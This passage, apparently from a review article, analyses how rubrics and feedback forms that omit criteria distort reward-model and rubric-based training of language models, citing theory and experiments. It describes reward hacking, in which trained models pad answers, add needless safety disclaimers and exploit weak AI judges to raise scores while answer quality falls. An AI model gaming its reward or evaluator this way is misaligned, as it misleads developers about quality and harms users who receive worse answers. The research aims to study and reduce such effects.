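This suggests a compromise for feedback forms between a blank comment box and a long list of boxes. The form could offer broad headings, such as "content", "manner" and "effects on other people", with space under each, and warn raters that most people overlook something. The headings would still direct attention, and whoever wrote them could leave one out. But a rater who sees "manner" might think of condescension even if the form's author never did.

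### Experiments on feedback for AI systems

Researchers have directly tested few of these effects on people whose judgements train a model. The closest studies cover the layout of a form, the information next to the options, and how people's criteria change as they read.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five layouts of the form. One layout put both questions on the same screen. Others put them on separate screens, or had people answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. The researchers then trained classifiers, models that predict a label, on the labels from each layout.

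The versions produced different shares of hateful and offensive labels, and the classifiers trained on those labels differed in their accuracy and predictions. The tweets and the two criteria were the same throughout, so the order and layout must have made the difference. The study shows that the effect of a layout change can carry over into a model trained on the labels. The classifiers were based on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a current chatbot.

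**Information next to the options.** Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's preferences. A training algorithm has to assume something about how people choose, and if the assumption is wrong, it will learn the wrong thing from their choices. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the existing one.

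Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of clips, each showing a short route. A person could reasonably prefer the route that collected more points within the clip, which the researchers call partial return. She could also prefer the route whose decisions lost the least compared with the best possible play, a loss called regret. These criteria can favour different routes when one vehicle picks up coins while the other heads for the goal but doesn't get there before the clip ends.

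In one experiment, researchers showed 39 people the partial return of each route, showed 43 people the regret, and showed 42 people neither. They never told anyone to use the numbers, but the preferences of the first two groups shifted toward the measure they saw. Training on either group's preferences produced near-optimal driving more often than training on the third group's, except that the partial-return group and the third group had equal results with the largest amount of data.

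A developer couldn't normally do this, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the correct reward in advance. So the researchers also tried methods that a developer could use:

- **Training people to apply one of the two standards** worked for both when people stayed with the same game. But only the group trained on regret gave data that led to better driving. When people moved to a new game with a spaceship, those trained on partial return still applied it and those trained on regret didn't, possibly because they were tired.
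- **Changing only the wording of the question** had a significant effect for some standards in some settings.

Showing a number next to each route is similar to using a fixed list, because it makes one consideration more prominent without telling people to use it. The results therefore support the idea that a form can influence the judgements it records. But the participants judged vehicles on a grid, and the researchers point out that the standards they compared mostly coincide in ordinary chatbot training, where people judge single answers.

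The researchers argue that they changed only how people expressed their preferences, not their underlying goals. That is reasonable for the game, where everyone had learned the same scoring rules, but harder to maintain for a chatbot's answers. Nobody tells a rater how many points civility is worth, and if she forms her preference while filling in the form, changing how she expresses it may change the preference itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. A list could encourage this by suggesting what the developers want the system to learn.

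People's criteria can change as they read the outputs they are judging. Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for this in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggested criteria for evaluating a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched the grades. Practitioners added criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted existing criteria so that the same words covered different outputs by the end. The researchers describe this as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

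This is a small study without a comparison group, so it can't show how often drift occurs or whether the later criteria were better. But its participants judged real model outputs, and the result fits the business students' difficulty in naming their objectives in advance. The practitioners could revise their list, whereas a rater with a fixed list can only change how she interprets its words, and the form won't show that change.

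It is still an extrapolation from experiments on cars, jobs and jam to say that raters overlook missing criteria, give split criteria too much weight or judge worse after analysing their reasons. The same is true of the claim that a list reminds them of things they would otherwise forget. Raters differ from the people in these experiments partly because they use the same form repeatedly. With practice, they might learn to consider things that aren't on the list, or they might stop looking for them.

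## What does a model learn about a criterion that nobody scored?

To work out what a model can learn from a rater who dislikes the condescending bread answer, it helps to write her opinion as a weighted sum. If V is the value of an answer to her, then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures how well the answer does on one of the n criteria that matter to her, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The form lists only some of these criteria. Adding the weighted scores is a simplification because criteria can interact. For example, politeness hardly improves advice that would poison someone. Two criteria are enough for most of the argument. Let x be completeness, which is on the form, and z be civility, which isn't. Both have a weight of 1, so V = x + z.

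### Overall preferences and a reward model that reads the answer

In the most favourable case, raters choose the better of two answers and the reward model gets the full text of both. It can then learn to score condescending answers lower because raters tend to choose the other answer, even though civility isn't on the rating form.

This works only if the answers differ in the right ways. If every condescending answer is also incomplete, the choices can't show which fault the raters minded. Rare faults may also leave hardly any trace in the choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a reward fitted to choices can't contain more information about what people want than the choices do. One choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no.

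Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and argue that an overall score is the least informative kind of feedback, because it compresses every criterion into one number. But the number of scores matters less than what they depend on. A single score from the reward model would be enough if it equalled V, because raising the score would then raise V, whatever mixture of criteria produced the increase.

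### Overall preferences predicted from the listed scores

A developer who wants a reward that people can read might instead look for the weights on the listed criteria that best predict raters' overall opinions. The only input is now x. Suppose each rater gives an overall rating equal to V, and the developer fits a straight line to the ratings by least squares. The slope of that line, b, is the fitted weight of completeness:

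b = cov(x, V) / var(x)

Here var(x) is the variance of the completeness scores, which measures their spread, and cov(x, V) is their covariance with V, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Since V = x + z, the covariance has two parts:

b = (var(x) + cov(x, z)) / var(x) = 1 + cov(x, z) / var(x)

The true weight is 1. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. If civility had weight w instead of 1, the extra term would be w times as large.

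Suppose that more complete answers tend to be more condescending, so that x and z have a correlation of −0.6, and that both have a variance of 1. The covariance is then −0.6 and the fitted weight is 0.4. The raters' dislike of condescension makes them appear to care less about completeness than they do. With a correlation of +0.6, the fitted weight would be 1.6. If the correlation were −0.6 but civility mattered twice as much to the raters, the fitted weight would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the developer would conclude that people prefer incomplete answers. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to choices distorts the weights in the same direction and also shrinks them somewhat.

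A good fit doesn't show that the list covers everything raters care about, either. When the correlation between completeness and the omitted criterion is −0.6, completeness explains only 20% of the variation in V, which might make a developer suspicious. At +0.6 it explains 80%, although the list still leaves out half of what raters care about. The correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 could therefore match closely even if the list omits a criterion that usually goes along with correctness.

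The bias does most harm when a form lists several criteria. If the form in the example also lists accuracy, with a weight of 1 and no correlation with the other two criteria, the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness. A policy trained on these weights could get a higher reward by giving up two points of completeness for one of accuracy, even though raters value the two equally. The reward still doesn't respond to civility itself.

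### A reward that adds up the listed scores

A rubric reward uses no overall preference. In the two-criterion example, the reward is x, so training can change civility only as a by-product. If the changes that raise completeness by one point also lower civility by c points, the reward rises by 1 while V changes by 1 − c, so training makes answers worse whenever c is greater than 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a reward based on a medical rubric before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, less than paraphrasing the answer did, because no criterion forbade such tests. Naming a checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

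That last figure shows that even a listed criterion can have little influence on a summed score. Each criterion adds its weight to the total, however hard it is to meet. With equal weights, reminding a patient to drink water adds as much as correctly deciding whether the patient needs emergency care, and is far easier to do. As one would expect, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on such rewards improved completeness but worsened every other quality their AI judges rated.

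### Why harder optimisation costs more

Civility and completeness may not conflict at first. They start to conflict when both need something scarce, such as space in the answer or the reader's attention. Call this effort, and suppose there are ten units of it. If *a* units go to the listed criterion and *b* to the unlisted one, let

V = √*a* + √*b*, with *a* + *b* = 10

The square roots express diminishing returns, since the first unit of effort on a criterion improves it more than the tenth does. The reward is √*a* alone.

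| Effort on the listed criterion | Effort on the unlisted criterion | Reward | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A policy that starts in the top row increases both the reward and V until it reaches the equal split. After that, the reward keeps rising but V falls, slowly at first. Moving from 5 units to 7 lowers V by 0.09, while moving the last unit lowers it by 0.84. By the bottom row, the reward is 41% higher than at the equal split and V is 29% lower, but a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

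The bottom row assumes that the reward alone determines what the policy does. But a language model usually writes civilly before this training begins, and some of that civility may survive. Wang and Huang use a number λ between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, with the rest following the true weights. If λ is one half in the budget example, the policy behaves as if the listed criterion had a weight of 1 and the unlisted one a weight of 0.5. It spends 8 units on the first and 2 on the second, and V is 4.24, only 5% below the best possible. Wang and Huang prove that such a policy never spends more than the ideal amount on unlisted criteria, and normally spends less. They describe this result as inevitable, but their proof establishes only the direction of the shift, and the loss can be small.

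### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In the budget example, the loss stops at 29% because the unlisted criterion can't contribute less than zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examined when the loss has no such limit. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can require reducing another.

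The theorem concerns the feasible states of the world that have at least a given level of utility. Suppose that, for every level, these states form a compact set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Then, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually drives utility down to any chosen level or lower. Conversely, if any of the sets isn't compact, the guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

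The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the machine's objective among all feasible states at least as good as the chosen level. The machine can still raise that score by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one. The new state must be worse than the chosen level, since no feasible state at or above that level scores higher. The budget example illustrates this result if natural logarithms replace the square roots. An equal split then gives V = 3.22, a split of 9.99 and 0.01 gives −2.30, and V falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

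Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a less extreme example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. Optimizing only revenue and engagement ends with those two at 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. During optimization, the total first rises and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair.

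How far the theorem applies to chatbots depends on its assumptions:

- **More of every attribute is always better.** This is true of accuracy but not of length, humor or detail.
- **Every attribute uses up resources, and the machine can lower one without affecting the others.** A civil tone takes few extra words, so dropping it frees very little. If careful reasoning makes an answer both accurate and coherent, a policy can't easily sacrifice coherence for accuracy.
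- **Optimisation continues to the limit.** Developers stop training after a certain number of steps, and the theorem doesn't tell them how soon the harm begins.
- **The neglected attribute can fall far enough.** The rudest possible answer about bread is merely unpleasant, but bad advice about chest pain could kill someone.

The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about fixed lists under strong optimisation, not as a forecast for any particular chatbot.

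### Paying only for what one can measure

Economists studied the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The model asks how much a school should pay per unit of measured basic skills if it can't measure higher-order thinking at all. When the test is perfectly accurate, the best rate is

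α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on higher-order thinking gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder that effort gets when she does more on basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching compete for her time, C₁₂ is positive and the school should pay less for basic skills than they are worth. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more than they are worth.

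If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4, the same as the fitted weight in the omitted-variable example. The calculations match because both subtract the 0.6 units of the unmeasured quality lost with each extra unit of the measured one. A fitted weight of 0.4 for completeness may therefore be sensible if training for completeness makes answers more condescending. It is a mistake if the correlation was an accident of the sample, for instance because one contractor who wrote example answers was both thorough and rude.

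Sometimes it is best not to reward a measurable criterion at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who divides his effort between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder cares only about how much he works in total, she should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would lead him to put all his effort into meeting the deadline. The equivalent for a language model is to leave a criterion out of the reward when improving it would crowd out something essential that nobody can score.

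This advice relies on the builder doing some good work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The argument doesn't assume that a model enjoys its work, but earlier training can play the same part by giving the model good habits, which a narrow reward might weaken.

### What would limit the damage

An unlisted criterion is harmed less if work on a listed one also improves it. In the budget example, suppose that each unit of effort on the listed criterion also adds the equivalent of a fifth of a unit of effort on the unlisted one. Putting all ten units into the listed criterion then gives V = √10 + √2 ≈ 4.58, only 3.5% below the best possible. A developer who can't score a quality directly could therefore list something that tends to accompany it.

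However, a correlation in the starting model's answers may not survive training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a reward correlates with true value under a starting policy, but optimising the reward leaves true value lower than it was at the start. In one of the paper's simulations, higher average speed went with shorter commutes while cars drove in the usual way. Training a policy to maximise speed broke that correlation and made commutes longer.

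Weak optimisation is another protection. Marklund and colleagues study very capable agents with fixed objectives. They prove that, under certain conditions, limiting the agents' capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The right amount is hard to find. In the table, V peaks at the equal split but the reward doesn't, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality, such as raters' overall preferences, to notice the peak.

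Holding every unmentioned attribute constant would also work, since any gain on the objective would then be a real gain. But nobody can deliberately hold constant something they haven't identified, so developers instead use a general penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a formula for the improvement that remains certain:

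gain in V ≥ *r*G − √(1 − *r*²) × √(D² − G²)

G is the gain in the average reward, and *r* is the correlation between the reward and V in the starting model's behaviour. D, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. The reward and V are both in standard deviations.

In the earlier example, completeness has a correlation of 0.89 with V if complete answers tend to be civil, and 0.45 if they tend to be condescending. Suppose training raises the reward by one standard deviation. If D is 1.2, V will rise by at least 0.60 with the higher correlation, but could fall by as much as 0.15 with the lower one. If D is 2, the guaranteed rise shrinks to 0.12 and the possible fall grows to 1.10. A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues also found. But a developer can't calculate *r* without some measure of V, which the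 listed scores don't provide.

Developers usually base the penalty on a different distance, the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates aren't rare enough. A policy can then earn an unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured didn't seem to have this problem. A rubric reward can't exceed 1, which rules out an unlimited reward but doesn't limit the harm to an unlisted criterion. A penalty can also hold back improvements developers want. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored the quality of medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

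Finally, developers can update the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if, at each stage, the person lists the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources. In the budget example, the person lists whichever criterion has received less effort, and the process stops at the equal split. The proof assumes that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. The person must also know which attributes would now add the most utility, and a developer cannot learn this from raters if the form records only the listed criteria.

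Early results from training are modest. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. Adding two criteria, one for factual correctness and one against unnecessary content, raised the figure to 4.3%. Having an AI model add new criteria at every training step raised it to 10.6%. Most of the weight in these rubrics still rewarded including particular content, and after either change the answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

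## What happens when a model is trained against a written rubric?

If the budget example is a good guide, training on a rubric will improve answers at first but, if it goes on long enough, will then make them worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Several research teams have trained models on rubrics and seen both effects. Most of their models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest chatbots.

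### Reported gains

In medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on scores from an AI judge that had no rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That gain can't come from learning what a judge with a rubric rewards, because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong.

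Gunjal and colleagues also compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training. The model scored 23.9% after training on the judge's unaided marks, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric that another model had written from the reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well (34.8%). AI judges of every size also picked the better of two answers more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

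*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports gains on more general requests. A large model wrote a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions, based on the ways that sample answers of varying quality could fail. An AI judge scored pairs of answers against the checklists, and small programs helped check exact requirements, such as a minimum number of commas. A smaller model was then trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

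Checklist feedback improved the smaller model on all five benchmarks, which no other kind of feedback in the study did. The model gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test whether answers meet detailed requirements. It also gained 3 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's. On another instruction-following test, the checklists raised the model's average from 77.3 to 78.6, while scoring answers on UltraFeedback's four fixed criteria lowered it to 74.6. Training with one leading reward model produced much better results than the checklists on a benchmark of general conversation, but it lowered the smaller model's scores on two tests of following instructions.

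In early runs, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and the checklists didn't catch this. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the outputs, so they added one item by hand to every checklist, with the highest possible weight. It required a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information, in a manner that suits the context, such as professional or friendly. The condescending bread answer could fail that item.

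Most of these gains are on tests that check whether an answer meets the criteria on a list. HealthBench, for example, is a collection of rubrics. Such tests are a fair way to find out whether the training works, but they can miss damage to qualities that aren't on any list.

### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for that damage by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of which took part in the training, checked the results.

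The reward can rise for two reasons even when the answers don't improve. The judge may decide that an answer meets a criterion when it doesn't, or the answer may meet the criteria but be worse in other ways.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers gave the panel the same answers and rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

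The judges made three kinds of error, about equally often. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer didn't state, or accepted a point that was only related to the right one. The first error is easy to make with HealthBench's two-part neck criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions.

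Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But because the panel scored with the rubric, it can't be used to find gaps in the rubric.

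To look for such gaps, the researchers had the same panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

### Answers that win with the rubric and lose without it

In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

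The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change when the same two models answered questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Original model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
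| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's, which explains the fall in conciseness and may explain much of the fall in factual correctness. The panel's instructions based the factual score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower. Answers that met more of the criteria requiring particular content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. This is still bad for patients, who have more false claims to read, but it doesn't show that each claim became more likely to be false.

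The panel that judged without the rubric also worked from a list. Its instructions defined the five qualities in the table before asking for an overall score. Under them, a response that listed many items but got several wrong should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. So the experiment compared verdicts based on two lists, one of which included conciseness. Someone who wanted the most thorough answer possible might prefer the rubric's verdicts.

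In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. They preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical pairs, so the medical result probably doesn't depend on one particular set of instructions. But they almost never preferred it in creative and other writing (0% and 1%), and did so in only 24% and 45% of general dialogue pairs. In science they disagreed sharply, at 1% and 90%. Training on a rubric can therefore make answers better or worse, depending on the subject and the judge.

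Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so chance may have affected the size of the differences. They also used a panel of AI models as the standard of quality. The panel scored about 80 out of 100 on a common measure of agreement with medical and science experts, but that check covered only whether answers met individual criteria. An expert might agree with the panel that an answer mentions dehydration but disagree about which of two answers is better.

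### What the rubrics paid for

The researchers' explanation is that the rubrics said much more about what to include than about what to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics into two broad groups:

- **Presence criteria** reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain style of formatting. They held 90.2% of the weight.
- **Absence criteria** reward an answer for avoiding something, such as an invented claim. The researchers also put criteria here that require the judge to verify that the answer is true. Together these held 8.6% of the weight.

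In HealthBench, the split was more even, at 76.1% and 22.5%. HealthBench's rubrics also agreed more often with the verdicts the panel gave without a rubric, on 58.5% of prompts with a clear winner compared with 27.8% for the training rubrics. The questions also differed, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

Most rubrics probably lean this way because it is easier to write criteria for what an answer should include than for what it should leave out. Someone writing a rubric on why bread didn't rise can list old yeast and a cold kitchen as likely causes, but can't list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or offend. Few would think to forbid a condescending remark such as "most people learn this as children".

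During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these criteria by adding a line about seeing a doctor, whether or not the user needs one.

This analysis is correlational. Presence scores, answer length and the number of false claims rose together, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the damage would disappear. A result from Gunjal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. Their trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without the "pitfall" criteria in its rubrics. But a model had written those pitfalls, perhaps badly, and HealthBench mostly rewards presence, so it isn't well suited to detecting the loss of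 absence criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial advice with easier points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

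To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined the verdicts. They evaluated the models on physician-written criteria held out of training, which cover whether an answer gets the decision right for that user. The untrained model scored 54.1, and the model trained on a weighted sum scored 26.0. When related criteria had to be met together to earn any credit, the score was 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave one mark, it was 36.7.

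Changing how the criteria were combined therefore recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, so the original method can't explain all of it. Limiting the length of answers made them 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so long-windedness is probably more a symptom than a cause. Gaps in the rubric could account for some of the remaining loss, because no way of combining criteria can penalise a needless test that none of them mentions.

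### Listed criteria that decline

A quality can stop improving during training even when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria in a set of chatbot rubrics into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total reward kept rising, but the score for communication style stopped improving.

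The five scores overlap because an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others, so the researchers removed from each score whatever the other four could predict. The adjusted scores for communication style and factual reliability clearly fell during training. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight within communication style, also fell steadily. The rubrics included these criteria, but other criteria had more weight in total, and the model could meet more of them by writing more.

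Xia and colleagues tried to make each dimension count equally, so that an answer couldn't win just by doing well in the dimension with the most criteria. For each prompt, the training program calculates how far each of the model's answers is above or below their average in each dimension, puts these differences on a common scale, and averages them across dimensions.

The model's average score on Arena-Hard late in training rose from 67.4 to 72.5, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 40.7% to 49.7%. The gain on HealthBench was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7, perhaps because the medical rubrics were more balanced to begin with. Taking a plain average of the five scores, without first putting them on a common scale, lowered the Arena-Hard result to 64.8, because the dimensions whose scores varied most dominated the average.

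This method can only redistribute weight among criteria that someone has written. If none of the five dimensions includes a criterion about condescension, weighting them equally won't add one.

### Repairs that rely on the written criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which the reward ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step. It ignores the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt. The aim is to keep a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, by making that criterion often not count.

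Suppose two answers each score 4 points more than the average for their prompt. One gets all 4 points from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead varies more, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

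Dropping about half of the criteria hardly changed a model's best score, but it slowed the later decline. Late in training, the average score on a set of science questions was 57.4 with dropping and 50.4 without it. On difficult HealthBench questions, the averages were 30.1 and 28.2. A strong AI judge gave these scores using the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they don't show whether unlisted qualities improved. There is little reason to expect that they did, because on average the method leaves the relative weights of the written criteria unchanged and gives unwritten criteria no weight.

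In the full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training begins. In a medical rubric, these might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all of that group's criteria. The smaller model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with this method, compared with 26.0 with the weighted sum. A larger model scored 45.8, compared with 29.5. Despite the improvement, the smaller model still did much worse than before any training.

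Grouping alone adds no new considerations, but the model that forms the groups also writes a "failure clause" for each one, a condition that cancels the group's credit however good the rest of the answer is. A clause might cover advice that delays urgent care, even if no criterion did. Before any training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered its reward by 5.8 points under the full method but hardly changed the weighted sum. Failure clauses can therefore add a consideration that the rubric's author left out, but only if the grouping model includes it before the trained model's behavior is known. Removing the clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria by 2.3 points.

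*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses a common error in which AI judges give credit for something an answer doesn't contain. In one of its examples, a rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway.

To measure how often AI graders credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, researchers took 1,000 answers and deleted the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the full answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%.

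One method has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and it rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

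When the rubric was revised during training, accuracy on a test of medical research questions was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary rubric training. For one of the three models, a different training algorithm came within 0.2 points of this result, so some of the gain may be available with less effort. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once. Using the final, rewritten rubric from the start recovered only 5% of the gain on difficult HealthBench questions, so the improvement seems to depend on revising the rubric as the model changes.

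The method deliberately keeps new considerations out of the rubric. A revision must preserve the original requirement, and a separate review checks that it does. Outside the rubric, the reward depends on relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that fails completely on any of these loses half its reward. That would help with padded answers, but the researchers chose these three qualities in advance, so they amount to another fixed list.

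### Repairs that can bring in something new

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric while the model is training. For each prompt, they take eight answers from the current model and eight from an earlier version of it. Another AI model compares these in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into new weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, the reward for that step uses about eight new criteria along with the original ones.

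One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this and get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Comparing the two answers could produce a new criterion that distinguishes them.

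Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. A missing criterion can change an answer's reward by at most its own weight, so the error in each training update can't exceed the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Adding a criterion that belongs on the list lowers this limit. In their experiments, the method improved results by up to 8% compared with training on the original rubrics alone. They present it as a way to get closer to the true list of criteria, not to recover all of it.

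This method can add a consideration that nobody wrote down. If one answer about the bread is condescending and the other is civil, the comparing model might add a criterion against talking down to the user. If both are condescending, it has no difference to notice, and it is instructed to base every criterion on one of the answers. The model also decides which differences matter and how much. A rater's objection to condescension has no effect on whether the criterion appears.

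Xia and colleagues instead bring in people's overall preferences. They start with an ordinary reward model, fitted to choices between whole answers. From its score they subtract the part that the rubric's dimensions already predict, so that the reward doesn't count the same quality twice, and they treat the remainder as one more dimension. If raters tended to choose civil answers, a preference for civility could remain after the subtraction and influence the model, even though the rubric doesn't list civility.

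| Reward | Average Arena-Hard score late in training |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Overall preferences only | 77.1 |
| Rubric and preferences added together | 78.1 |
| Rubric and the part of preferences it doesn't predict | 79.6 |

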